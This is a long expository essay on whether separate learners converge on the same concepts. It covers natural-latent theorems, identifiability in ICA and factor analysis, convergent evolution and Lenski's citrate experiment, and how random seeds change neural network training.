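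Earlier theorems in the programme tried to explain why such summaries should exist, but had two serious gaps. One of these theorems, the telephone theorem, considers an endless chain of variables, each of which depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can only be lost along the way, so the amount left must settle at some limit, and whatever survives in the limit is passed on perfectly. But the theorem guarantees perfect transmission only at infinite distance, while everyday concepts involve finite distances and finite numbers of objects. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone across the room but not to anyone in another galaxy, and the concept of a window covers a finite number of windows.

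The other theorem generalises a result in statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. If a short summary of a large set of observations preserves everything they reveal about some hidden parameters, then most of the observations follow distributions of one convenient form. The theorem can't explain why a short summary exists, because it assumes one. Such a summary may not exist even when the hidden parameter is a single number. No summary much shorter than the full set of observations preserves everything they reveal about the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails.

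Wentworth has accepted both criticisms and said that the finite case proved harder than expected. He defended the loose early proofs by arguing that there is little point in making a definition rigorous before knowing that it is the right one. The 2025 theorem partly addresses the criticisms, since it needs only two finite observations and gives explicit error bounds. It works best with few parts. The bound for 1,000 separate rolls of a die is poor, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating them as two batches of 500. The claim that everyday things have short summaries is still based on examples and intuition.

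### From a translatable variable to a shared concept

Bob's list of flips determines the coin, but Bob has never grouped flips by coin, as the person who counts the heads does. A concept is a summary that a learner uses. The theorem shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the learner has extracted it, so it doesn't establish that learners share a concept.

The result also doesn't show that anyone could extract Alice's variable from Bob's in practice. Entropy measures the uncertainty left to an observer with unlimited computing power. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If Bob stored Alice's variable scrambled by such a function, the uncertainty about Λ_A given Λ_B would be zero, but translating Λ_B into Λ_A would still be infeasible. Researchers who hope to find human concepts inside an AI system need a translation they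 can carry out.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that learners will use natural latents. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a learner that has to pass information through a narrow channel, such as a limited memory, will tend to keep it and discard the rest. If Bob could carry only one bit from the first ten flips to the next ten, a sensible choice would be whether most were heads. With ties broken at random, this bit identifies the coin 98% of the time. Second, a natural latent is also the largest variable that can be read from each observation separately, so a learner that must cope with missing or faulty observations will tend to rely on it.

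They offer both as intuitions, not theorems, and the first depends on how little the channel can carry. With ten bits of memory, Bob can keep the whole list and doesn't need the coin. The programme also lacks a theory of learning that shows how much data and computation a learner needs to find a natural latent. Without one, we can't rule out that a great many approximate natural latents exist and that a learner's design, training and goals determine which ones it learns.

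Learners with the same information can still have different concepts. Any sizeable patch of a spinning gear reveals both its speed and its temperature. The pair is approximately a natural latent, so two learners should share it. But the theorem doesn't determine how each learner divides it up. One could store speed and temperature while another stored two different blends of them, from which both can be recovered. Choosing different parts might help. The gear and the still air around it would share mostly temperature, and the gear and another that it turns would share speed. To separate the two concepts, a learner needs observations of parts that have mainly speed or mainly temperature in common.

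### When predictions fix the coordinates too

Machine learning researchers have studied this last problem under the name "identifiability". A model is identifiable if its predictions determine its hidden variables, apart from a stated set of harmless changes such as reordering them.

Independent component analysis looks for independent causes behind a set of observations. If two people speak in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a blend of the voices, and the method tries to recover the voices from the recordings. If each recording is a weighted sum, and at most one voice follows a bell curve, the recordings determine the voices except for their order, sign and volume. If the blending can be any invertible function, they don't. A short construction shows why:

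1. Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, and relabel the values of each so that they follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. The relabelling can be undone, so no information is lost.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Independent bell curves of equal width stay independent when rotated.
3. Feed t₁ and t₂ into a function that undoes the first two steps and then blends as before. The observations come out exactly the same.

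One learner might therefore explain pictures of discs by their size and brightness, while another explains them by two half-and-half mixtures of size and brightness. The causes within each set are independent of each other, and both sets predict the same pictures, so more pictures would not distinguish the two models.

Extra assumptions can restore the result. One limits the allowed blending functions, as with the weighted sums. Another gives the learner side information, such as the time of day. If size varies more than brightness in the morning, t₁ and t₂ are correlated then, so a learner that requires causes to be independent at every hour has to reject t₁ and t₂.

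Factor analysis explains test scores by a few underlying abilities, called factors. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factors remain indeterminate even when a researcher knows how many there are and has settled the rotation. Peeters treats factor analysis as the simplest case of a generative neural network.

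A calculation for a single factor F, with bell curves throughout, shows how large this effect can be. Split F into the part that the scores predict, with a share ρ² of its variance, and an unpredictable remainder. Now reverse the sign of the remainder. The new factor has exactly the same relation to every score as the old one, but its correlation with the old one is only

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

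If the scores predict 90% of the variance, the two factors correlate at 0.8. If they predict half, the correlation is zero, even though both factors explain the scores equally well. Redundancy excludes such cases because it requires the observations to determine the hidden variable, so ρ² equals 1.

Some common training objectives leave much less freedom. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label or next word y, given an input x, as

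p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x)

where f(x) is the representation in the last layer, g(y) is a list of weights for each label, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing any label with a fixed label y₀ removes Z:

log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

Suppose a second network, with representation f′ and weights g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and label. Then the right-hand sides are equal for every y. If the representations have d dimensions, and d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent in both networks, solving these equations for f gives f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input x, so the two representations are the same up to a linear map.

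Each assumption is needed. With too few labels, the equations do not determine f. A network that recognises ten digits has nine differences, so if its last layer has 512 dimensions, the predictions constrain nine directions and leave 503 free. The result also applies only to the layer that feeds the output. Even there, a linear map can change the representation considerably. Doubling a direction in f and halving the matching weights in g leaves the predictions the same, but may change which inputs are nearest neighbours.

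The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that the predictions are exactly equal. Suppose two networks with two-dimensional last layers sort pictures into five kinds, numbered 0 to 4. The first network places pictures of kind k on a circle at an angle of 72k degrees, and the second at 144k degrees, so kinds that are neighbours in one network are not neighbours in the other. In each network, the weight vector for each kind has length ρ and points in the same direction as the pictures of that kind. Both networks pick the right kind every time, with more confidence as ρ grows. The KL divergence between their predictions falls from 0.33 at ρ = 5 to 0.02 at ρ = 10 and 0.00004 at ρ = 20. But with equal numbers of each kind, no linear map from one representation to the other does better than guessing the average.

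The proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also increases a scale factor ρ until the predictions become certain and the divergence vanishes. In the example, the circular arrangement shows up in the predictions only through the tiny probabilities assigned to the wrong kinds. Two networks can have a small average divergence without agreeing on those probabilities, though exactly equal predictions would require them to agree.

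The two networks in the example still have the same hidden variable in terms of information, because a table that pairs each cluster in one with a cluster in the other translates perfectly between them. They differ only in which kinds are close to which.

### What this requires of real learners

The theorem on natural latents allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. Suppose two instruments record the weather. On calm days both read "calm". In a storm both register the storm, and the first also records 1,000 random bits. Alice's hidden variable is the first instrument's full record, and Bob's is only whether there is a storm. Alice expects a storm one day in a million and Bob one day in a thousand, but they agree on everything else.

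By Alice's probabilities, the second instrument leaves an average of just 0.001 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, so that variable is very nearly a natural latent. Alice's and Bob's predictions diverge by less than 0.01 bits. By Bob's probabilities, however, Bob's variable leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Alice's, because the rare case contains so much information. Wentworth has acknowledged this weakness and points to a version of the theory, based on program length, that avoids it.

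Real learners also rarely have a clearly labeled hidden variable. In a neural network, someone has to decide which pattern of activity counts as Λ, then check that it accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. A language model that can look back at all the earlier text is like Bob with the list of flips, because it does not have to compress the past into a small variable before predicting what comes next.

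Above all, the theorems assume that the learners' predictions already agree. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observations, but they must assign the same probability to every combination of them, including combinations neither has seen. Two learners can match on all their training examples and still differ on unseen combinations. They also differ whenever one predicts better than the other. If Bob noticed that the coin tends to repeat its last result, his probabilities would no longer match Alice's, and the theorem would not guarantee that Alice's two coins had any counterpart in Bob's model.

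## What happens when biological evolution is repeated

Biologists have evidence from both observation and experiment on whether separate processes of trial and error reach the same result.

### Convergence in nature

Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a layer of light-sensitive cells, but their last common ancestor had no such eye. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit the eye, while in octopuses they run behind the cells. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that at least 49 animal lineages separately evolved organs with clusters of light-sensitive cells. These organs come in six types, from simple spots to camera eyes, and each type arose at least five times.

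Bats and toothed whales both hunt by echolocation, emitting sounds and locating prey from the echoes. Most bats produce these sounds with the larynx, while toothed whales use structures in their nasal passages. On one Caribbean island after another, some *Anolis* lizards evolved long legs for running on tree trunks and others evolved short legs for creeping along twigs. But, as Powell and Mariscal objected, these lizards began with nearly the same developmental machinery.

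Lineages that face the same problem can also solve it with different anatomy. Woodpeckers use their beaks to get grubs out of wood, while aye-ayes use a long finger. Blount and colleagues trace the difference to the anatomy each lineage inherited, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers that could be lengthened for the task.

Sometimes a repeatable outcome depends on an accident that was itself repeated. Marine sticklebacks colonised several Canadian lakes within the last 12,000 years. Some of these lakes now have two forms, one that feeds on the bottom and one that feeds in open water, but others with much the same conditions have only one. The likely reason is that the sea flooded the two-form lakes again, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first flood, and brought a second wave of colonists (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

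One objection to Conway Morris's view that evolution has few options is that each design depends on earlier accidents. For example, flight could evolve several times among theropods only because they already walked on two legs and had feathers or something like them. Conway Morris replies that a theropod-like body was likely too, because an older group of reptiles in the Triassic produced animals so similar to theropods that palaeontologists had classified one of them, *Shuvosaurus*, as a dinosaur. But this still compares reptiles with much the same body plan. Bacteria and archaea are a better case, because these two groups of single-celled organisms separated very early in the history of life and each evolved a rotating flagellum independently.

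Conway Morris's discussion of frogs shows why the argument is hard to test. Burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling frogs evolved separately in Madagascar and Asia. Asia has nothing like Madagascar's poisonous mantellas, but Conway Morris finds their counterpart in the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America. If we accept a match from anywhere in the world and ignore the places without one, hardly any form will look unique.

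Orgogozo makes a similar complaint about lists of convergent cases. Biologists tend to pick a striking resemblance first and then look for a condition the species share. White fur and feathers in snowy places seem to be a response to the need for camouflage, but the snow flea, a tiny insect-like animal that lives on snow, is dark. Most places also contain many species that live in different ways, which suggests that an environment permits many solutions.

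In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists believed to be unique with 55 that had arisen more than once. The unique ones were significantly older. Either early evolution was less repeatable, or these innovations also arose more than once and the other instances left no trace. Neither number is a rate, because neither accounts for the cases in which an innovation failed to evolve.

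In a similar count for genes, geneticists catalogued 1,008 cases in which researchers had linked a gene to an evolved difference between animals, plants or yeasts, and 111 genes accounted for 611 of them. Orgogozo warns that this count overstates the repetition, because researchers look first at genes that others have already implicated, and the catalogue omits failed searches. A survey of sticklebacks avoids part of this problem. Of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis, nine had separately lost DNA from the same short region, which controls a gene called *Pitx1*, and four had not. This gives a rate of repetition, but only among populations that had already evolved a reduced pelvis.

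### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They were identical except for a harmless genetic marker that distinguished six from the other six. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.6 generations) until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. The bacteria reproduce without sex and cannot exchange genes between flasks, so only mutation, selection and luck can make the populations differ. The experiment has run for more than 80,000 generations.

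Blount reviews what the populations had in common after the first few tens of thousands of generations.

| What researchers compared | What was alike | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness on glucose | All twelve improved quickly at first and more slowly later | Small differences persisted for at least 10,000 generations |
| Growth and size | All twelve evolved larger cells, faster growth and a shorter delay before growth | One population split into two types that have coexisted ever since |
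| Use of other sugars | All twelve lost the ability to live on ribose | After 2,000 generations, changes in fitness varied about a hundred times as much on maltose and lactose as on glucose |
| Genes | At least three genes had mutations in all twelve, while most genes had none in any | The exact mutations within a gene almost always differed, and four populations began to mutate much faster |

The result for maltose and lactose is the most informative. Daily selection for growth on glucose made the bacteria about equally good at using it. Because they were never selected for growth on maltose, the side effects of their different mutations on maltose use could accumulate unchecked.

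The similarities are also partly due to the design of the experiment. The flasks offer one main way to survive, and Blount suggests that the ancestor was already predisposed to get better at it in a few similar ways. The populations might have diverged more in a more varied environment, or if their ancestor had had different predispositions.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell but cannot take it up when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate. By then each population had undergone billions of mutations. There are only about 14 million possible single-letter changes to the genome, so each one had probably occurred many times in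 every population.

Shortly after generation 33,000, one flask turned cloudy because it held far more cells than usual. Blount, Borland and Lenski, who reported the case in 2008, ruled out contamination by showing that the cells had mutations found only in that population. They then searched the frozen samples and found the earliest citrate users at generation 31,500, where these made up about 0.5% of the cells.

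The new ability may have required a single, extremely rare mutation, or one that was useful only in cells that already had certain other mutations. If the mutation was merely rare, replays from every frozen sample should produce citrate users equally rarely, but if it depended on earlier mutations, replays from later samples should produce citrate users more often.

The team tested this in three experiments. In the first, 72 populations evolved in flasks for about 3,700 generations. In the second, they spread cells on 340 plates with citrate as the food and waited 59 days. The third was a larger version of the second, with 2,800 plates and about 40 trillion cells. The table shows how many replays produced citrate users.

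| Generation of the frozen sample | Flasks | First set of plates | Second set of plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

To see whether luck could explain the pattern, the researchers shuffled the successes among the samples a million times. In the flasks, the successful clones came from generation 31,750 on average, compared with an expected 24,917 if all samples were equally likely to succeed. Luck would produce an average this late less than 1% of the time. The largest experiment gave the weakest evidence by itself, with an 8% probability of its result arising by luck, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. For the three experiments together, that probability is below 0.01%.

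Even cells from the later samples seem to have needed two more mutations to use citrate. Seven of the eight successful plates in the last experiment had several colonies of citrate users, and one had 137. This suggests that one mutation occurred while the culture was still growing and that many cells had inherited it by the time the researchers spread them on the plates. But the colonies took at least eight days to appear, while established citrate users form visible colonies in two or three, which suggests that another mutation occurred on the plates.

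No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, so its rate of mutation to citrate use is probably below about one in 2.8 trillion per cell per generation. For clones that had already produced citrate users in a replay, new tests gave an estimated rate of one in 1.5 trillion. That estimate is based on only two mutants, and its margin of error overlaps the limit for the ancestor, so the replays are better evidence that something had changed. The later clones regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose at the same rate as the ancestor, so they did not simply mutate faster.

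### What had changed

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, identified the mutation that first allowed the cells to use citrate. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. A copying error had duplicated 2,933 letters of DNA and placed one copy of *citT* behind another gene's promoter, the DNA that switches a gene on. This promoter works when oxygen is present. The first cells to use citrate grew poorly on it. Further copies of the rearranged DNA improved their growth until they took over the flask.

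The researchers then put many copies of the arrangement into the ancestor and into cells from three branches of the population's family tree. Cells from the branch that had produced the citrate users grew well on citrate. The ancestor and the other two branches grew slowly and erratically. The arrangement's effect therefore depended on the cell's other mutations, an interaction geneticists call epistasis.

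The citrate users from the replays had all altered the same gene, but in different ways. Of the 19 the team examined, eight had duplications similar to the original, each with different boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself beside the gene and supplied its own promoter. Most of the others had larger rearrangements.

Later measurements showed that the arrangement's effect on fitness changed over the population's history. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put a single copy of the arrangement into strains from throughout that history. It raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, which is close to the smallest effect such tests can detect. In strains from 10,000 to 20,000 generations, on the line that led to the citrate users, it reduced fitness by 5.4%. In strains from 29,000 generations, it raised fitness by 2.4%.

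The mutation would therefore have been slightly useful on the first day of the experiment. But many other mutations then improved growth on glucose by much more, and cells with those mutations would have crowded out an early citrate user before it could improve. By generation 29,000, large gains on glucose were scarce, and a benefit of 2.4% was among the best still available. Leon and colleagues conclude that the innovation needed both the right genetic background and a period of weaker competition from other beneficial mutations. This modifies the inference from the replays but does not overturn it. A cell from the early generations can acquire the arrangement, but may gain so little from it that neither a flask nor a plate would reveal the change.

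How rarely the innovation evolves also depends on the feeding schedule. In other laboratories, *E. coli* starved in the presence of citrate has evolved strong citrate use within eight weeks. When a cell without the mutation cannot grow at all, even a weak ability to use citrate is valuable.

Conway Morris accepts that the outcome in Lenski's flask was due to chance but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild strains of *E. coli* can too, thanks to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. Strains that gain the ability from a plasmid are copying it rather than discovering it independently. Still, he is right that we can predict whether microbes in general will exploit citrate without knowing the history of any one population, though we do need that history to predict whether the population in a particular flask will.

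### Why the order of mutations matters

Biologists often picture these effects as a landscape. Each point is a possible genotype, or set of genes, and its height represents that genotype's fitness. Mutations move a population from one point to a neighbouring one, and selection favours uphill steps.

Suppose that only two mutations, A and B, are possible. The table gives the fitness of each combination in three imaginary landscapes.

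| Mutations present | Independent effects | Two peaks | B needs A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

When two mutations have independent effects, each helps whether or not the other is present, so every population eventually acquires both. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* states more generally that without epistasis for fitness, later mutations do not depend on earlier ones and no meaningful contingency remains.

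With two peaks, the first mutation to spread determines the outcome. A population with A has a fitness of 1.03 and would fall to 0.98 if it added B. A population with B stays at 1.02, because it could reach the higher peak only by losing B first. Most new mutations die out by chance while rare, and their chance of surviving is roughly proportional to their advantage. If A and B arise equally often, and one takes over before the other appears, A will take over about three times in five. Of twelve populations, about seven would end up with A and five with B. All twelve would be 2% or 3% fitter than their ancestor, so a researcher who measured only fitness would see little difference between them.

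This landscape also shows how chance turns into path dependence. Some replays from the original ancestor would end with A and others with B, but replays from a frozen sample that already had one of them would all end with that one.

The landscape in which B needs A is a simplified version of the citrate case. B alone is harmful and dies out, so a replay from the ancestor rarely reaches the peak at 1.10, but a replay from a cell with A can reach it as soon as B arises and survives. A is useless by itself, so it can spread only by luck or by sharing a cell with a beneficial mutation. The effect of the real citrate mutation changed from slightly useful to harmful and back to useful.

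A landscape with two mutations has four possible genotypes, and one with twenty has more than a million. Blount and colleagues caution in their review of replay experiments that there are too many relevant genotypes for anyone to map the possible paths. The picture of hills and valleys can also mislead, because a third mutation may open a way around a valley that looks impassable when only two are considered.

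### Replaying the evolution of a protein

Lenski's populations all began from the same clone. To find out how much the starting point matters over hundreds of millions of years, Xie and colleagues used proteins of the BCL-2 family, which help control when animal cells die. Some of these proteins bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The researchers inferred the sequences of extinct ancestors' proteins from those of living animals, then made the proteins in the laboratory. Four of their six starting proteins were reconstructed this way, and the other two were human.

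Three of the proteins had to lose their ability to bind NOXA, and the other three had to gain it. Xie and colleagues put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria and arranged for the virus to multiply well only if its protein bound as required. They ran four replicates from each starting protein. Each replicate lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

All 24 runs reached their target, but in different ways. One hundred new amino acids rose above 5% frequency in at least one run. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run, 23 recurred only among runs from the same starting protein, and four appeared in runs from different ones. Some of this divergence is unsurprising because half the proteins had the opposite target from the other half, but runs with the same target also had little in common when they began from different proteins.

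Each run ended with a mixed population of viruses, so even two copies of the protein from the same run could differ. Xie and colleagues measured variation as the probability that two randomly chosen copies differ at a variable site. Chance made runs from the same starting point vary about 30% more than single runs did. Path dependence made runs from different starting points vary about 80% more than runs from the same starting point. Together, they raised the variation to about 2.4 times that within a single run.

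The effect of chance was about the same for all pairs of starting proteins, but the effect of path dependence grew with the evolutionary distance between the two proteins. For proteins whose common ancestor lived near the origin of animals, path dependence roughly doubled the variation, an increase three times as large as the one due to chance. Chance and path dependence together raised the variation 3.2-fold.

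To find the reason, the researchers took sets of mutations that had produced the required binding in one protein and put them into the other proteins with the same target. Eleven of the twelve transplants failed, and the one that worked was between the two most similar proteins. The proteins had accumulated other changes over the family's history, even during periods when their binding stayed the same, and these changes made the transplanted mutations harmful or useless.

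Chance played a part because several sets of mutations could have the same effect. For instance, all four runs that started from the human protein MCL-1 acquired the same mutation. It weakened binding to NOXA only alongside certain helper mutations, which differed from run to run.

The researchers also selected for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, which the family had never evolved to do in nature. MCL-1, which binds both, readily evolved to bind only NOXA. Two descendants of the human protein BCL-2 had evolved in an earlier run to bind both partners as well. The viruses that carried them died out under the same selection, so proteins with the same binding behaviour differed in what they could evolve next.

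### How far the pattern holds

The review by Blount and colleagues finds that replicate populations are most alike in overall fitness and less alike in their underlying traits and genes. Experiments with yeast and viruses show a similar pattern. Orgogozo describes an experiment in which eight yeast populations adapted to a shortage of sulphate. Of the 16 clones sequenced, 15 had extra copies of the same gene for taking up sulphate, but the number of copies and the boundaries of the duplicated DNA varied. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits.

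Part of this pattern is built into the experiments. Lineages that lack the function being selected for tend to disappear, so the survivors are bound to share it. Function is also a less specific description than DNA sequence, just as "insulation" is less specific than "blubber", because many different sequences can encode a protein that binds BID but not NOXA.

Blount and colleagues also find that close relatives repeat each other's evolution more often than distant ones. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, show how strong the repetition can be when populations begin almost alike. They started five populations of *E. coli* in July 2015 and have given them no food since, so the bacteria live on the remains of the dead. They sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Among clones with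 normal mutation rates, 88.5% of the mutations were in 265 places, mostly genes, that together make up 5.7% of the genome and had each mutated in at least two populations.

Zion and colleagues also found signs of path dependence. The five populations contained 18 separate lineages, and 268 places had mutated in at least two of them. About a third of those places tended to mutate in lineages that had also mutated at another particular place. In most of these pairs, the mutations consistently appeared in the same order. These are correlations among a small number of lineages, and the researchers did not test them by adding or removing the mutations. If they do reflect path dependence, evolution can still be predictable, because when nearly every population takes the same first step, the later steps that depend on it will recur too.

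*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) casts doubt on the importance of relatedness. It compares ten lineages that separately colonised springs rich in hydrogen sulphide, a poison that stops cells from using oxygen. The lineages span 40 million years of divergence. For each of the 45 possible pairs, the researchers counted the genes whose activity in the gills had shifted in the same way. Close relatives shared no more of these genes than distant ones did, but fish from springs with similar water and climate shared more. The researchers could separate the two influences because closely related fish did not live in especially similar springs.

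Tobler and colleagues measured how active genes were, whereas Xie and colleagues compared protein sequences, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Wild fish may also adjust their gene activity to the water they are in, which would make fish from similar springs look alike, although earlier work found that some of the response to hydrogen sulphide is heritable. Even so, the study exposes a weakness in much of the evidence from nature, because when two lineages respond differently to what looks like the same environment, an observer may attribute to history a difference that the environment caused. Laboratory experiments like Xie and colleagues' avoid this problem by giving every lineage the same conditions.

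### Where the comparison with learning is weak

Evolution and training search in different ways. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and a population usually has to survive each intermediate step. In most neural networks, training adjusts many weights at once, in a direction calculated to reduce the error. A fitness valley that keeps bacteria from a better genotype may therefore be no obstacle to a network. Early citrate users would also have had to compete with hundreds of millions of other cells in the same flask, whereas an ordinary training run trains a single set of weights.

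A neural network may also be more tightly constrained than an evolving protein. Selection for one kind of binding leaves most of a protein's sequence free to vary. A network that has to predict the details of millions of pictures or sentences gets much more information about its errors, which may leave less room for arbitrary differences. The finding that 73 of 100 changes appeared only once is therefore a poor guide to how many of a network's features would be unique to one run.

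The hardest part of the comparison is deciding what in biology corresponds to a concept. A protein's binding is like a network's behaviour, and its amino acids are somewhat like the weights. A network's concepts lie somewhere between its behaviour and its weights. The biological evidence is a reason to expect networks trained on the same task to behave alike but have different weights. It doesn't show whether their concepts will be as similar as their behaviour or as different as their weights.

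## What changes when the same network is trained again

A machine learning researcher can train a small network tens of thousands of times, while biologists can replay a bacterial population a few thousand times at most. Such repetition shows how much the random seed affects a network's predictions, its errors and how it generalises to cases unlike its training examples.

### Where randomness enters training

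Before training begins, a program gives most weights small random values. It then shuffles the examples and divides them into batches, and each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one batch. Programs that train image classifiers often alter the pictures at random too, for instance by flipping or partly covering them. Even if a researcher fixes all these choices, the hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding errors.

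In language models, the seed can also change what the examples contain. The program that van der Wal and colleagues used shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of equal length, so the same document may follow different text in each run. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on a narrower task, the seed usually controls less. It sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small new output layer, while the rest of the network starts with the same weights in every run.

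Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites two studies in which the initial weights mattered more than the data order and one in which the data order mattered more. In a fourth study, changing a single bit in the initial weights made the runs disagree as much as changing every source of randomness did. Jordan obtained the same result, although it depended on how long training lasted. If any tiny difference can have the full effect, it makes little sense to attribute a share of the variation to each source.

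### When small changes matter

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes during training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen point.
2. Make two copies and slightly change the weights of one.
3. Train both to the end with the same batches, in the same order, and with every other random choice identical.
4. Compare the results.

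This corresponds to the version of Gould's thought experiment in which history is rewound and something is changed before it runs again, which tests for path dependence. Repeating the procedure from later and later points in training resembles the citrate replays.

The main comparison uses the loss barrier. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. For two trained networks A and B, one can blend their weights in any proportion α and ask how much worse the blend is than the networks themselves:

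barrier = highest value, for α between 0 and 1, of loss(αA + (1−α)B) − α·loss(A) − (1−α)·loss(B)

A barrier near zero means the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, whereas a high barrier means a ridge of higher loss separates them. The loss landscape is like a fitness landscape turned upside down, because training moves toward lower loss while selection moves toward higher fitness.

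Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. Suppose a network has two neurons. Each multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, the network gives the absolute value of x. With weights −1 and 1, it does the same. Averaging the two networks gives weights 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input and the barrier is high. The two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, and reordering the neurons in one of them removes the barrier.

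Kwok and colleagues therefore measured barriers both before and after reordering the neurons to match. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, changing one weight could send the copies to different basins. After 0.5% of training, small changes already had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to leave any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers at all, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar representations in a late layer. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions. The reordering method may have missed a better match, but it does lower barriers between networks with different initial weights, so the lack of any reduction here supports their conclusion.

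Networks were less sensitive when they were wider and shallower or when training began with smaller steps, but combining these changes did not remove the early sensitivity. Networks that had already been trained on another task were usually far more stable. However, more previous training did not always increase stability. In fine-tuning experiments with BERT, a language model, the version with the most previous training had the highest barriers on two of the tasks.

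The later copies agree because early training had already largely settled which of many solutions they would reach. This differs from the late bacterial samples, in which earlier mutations had made a rare outcome easier to reach.

### What a lucky seed is worth

Two networks in different basins can still be equally accurate. Jordan tested whether some seeds produce better networks than others by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage hardly carried over to new pictures.

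The reason is that errors on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of runs should get both right, and 21.8% did. A run's score is therefore like the number of heads from 10,000 biased coins, with a different bias for each picture. Such coins would give scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ in quality:

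√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

The estimate was about the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. After only four passes through CIFAR-10, by contrast, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. Seeds made some networks better than others early on, but longer training nearly eliminated the difference.

Two separately trained networks with equal accuracy typically disagree on about as many pictures as either gets wrong, which here is about one in 18. They disagree mostly over doubtful pictures. Among pictures that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. Chance therefore has little effect on how well a network recognises cats, but it does affect which borderline pictures the network labels as cats.

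Jordan also found two exceptions, in which real quality varied more between training runs. One was fine-tuning a large version of BERT, where real quality had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. The other was testing on data unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation in real quality was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

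In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how thoroughly training erases the effect of the starting weights' overall scale. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from 25 scales, with ten seeds for each. With simple gradient descent in small steps, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training pictures. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely narrowed the gap. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was about four percentage points. With a well-tuned standard procedure, the gap vanished and the networks reached 94.2%.

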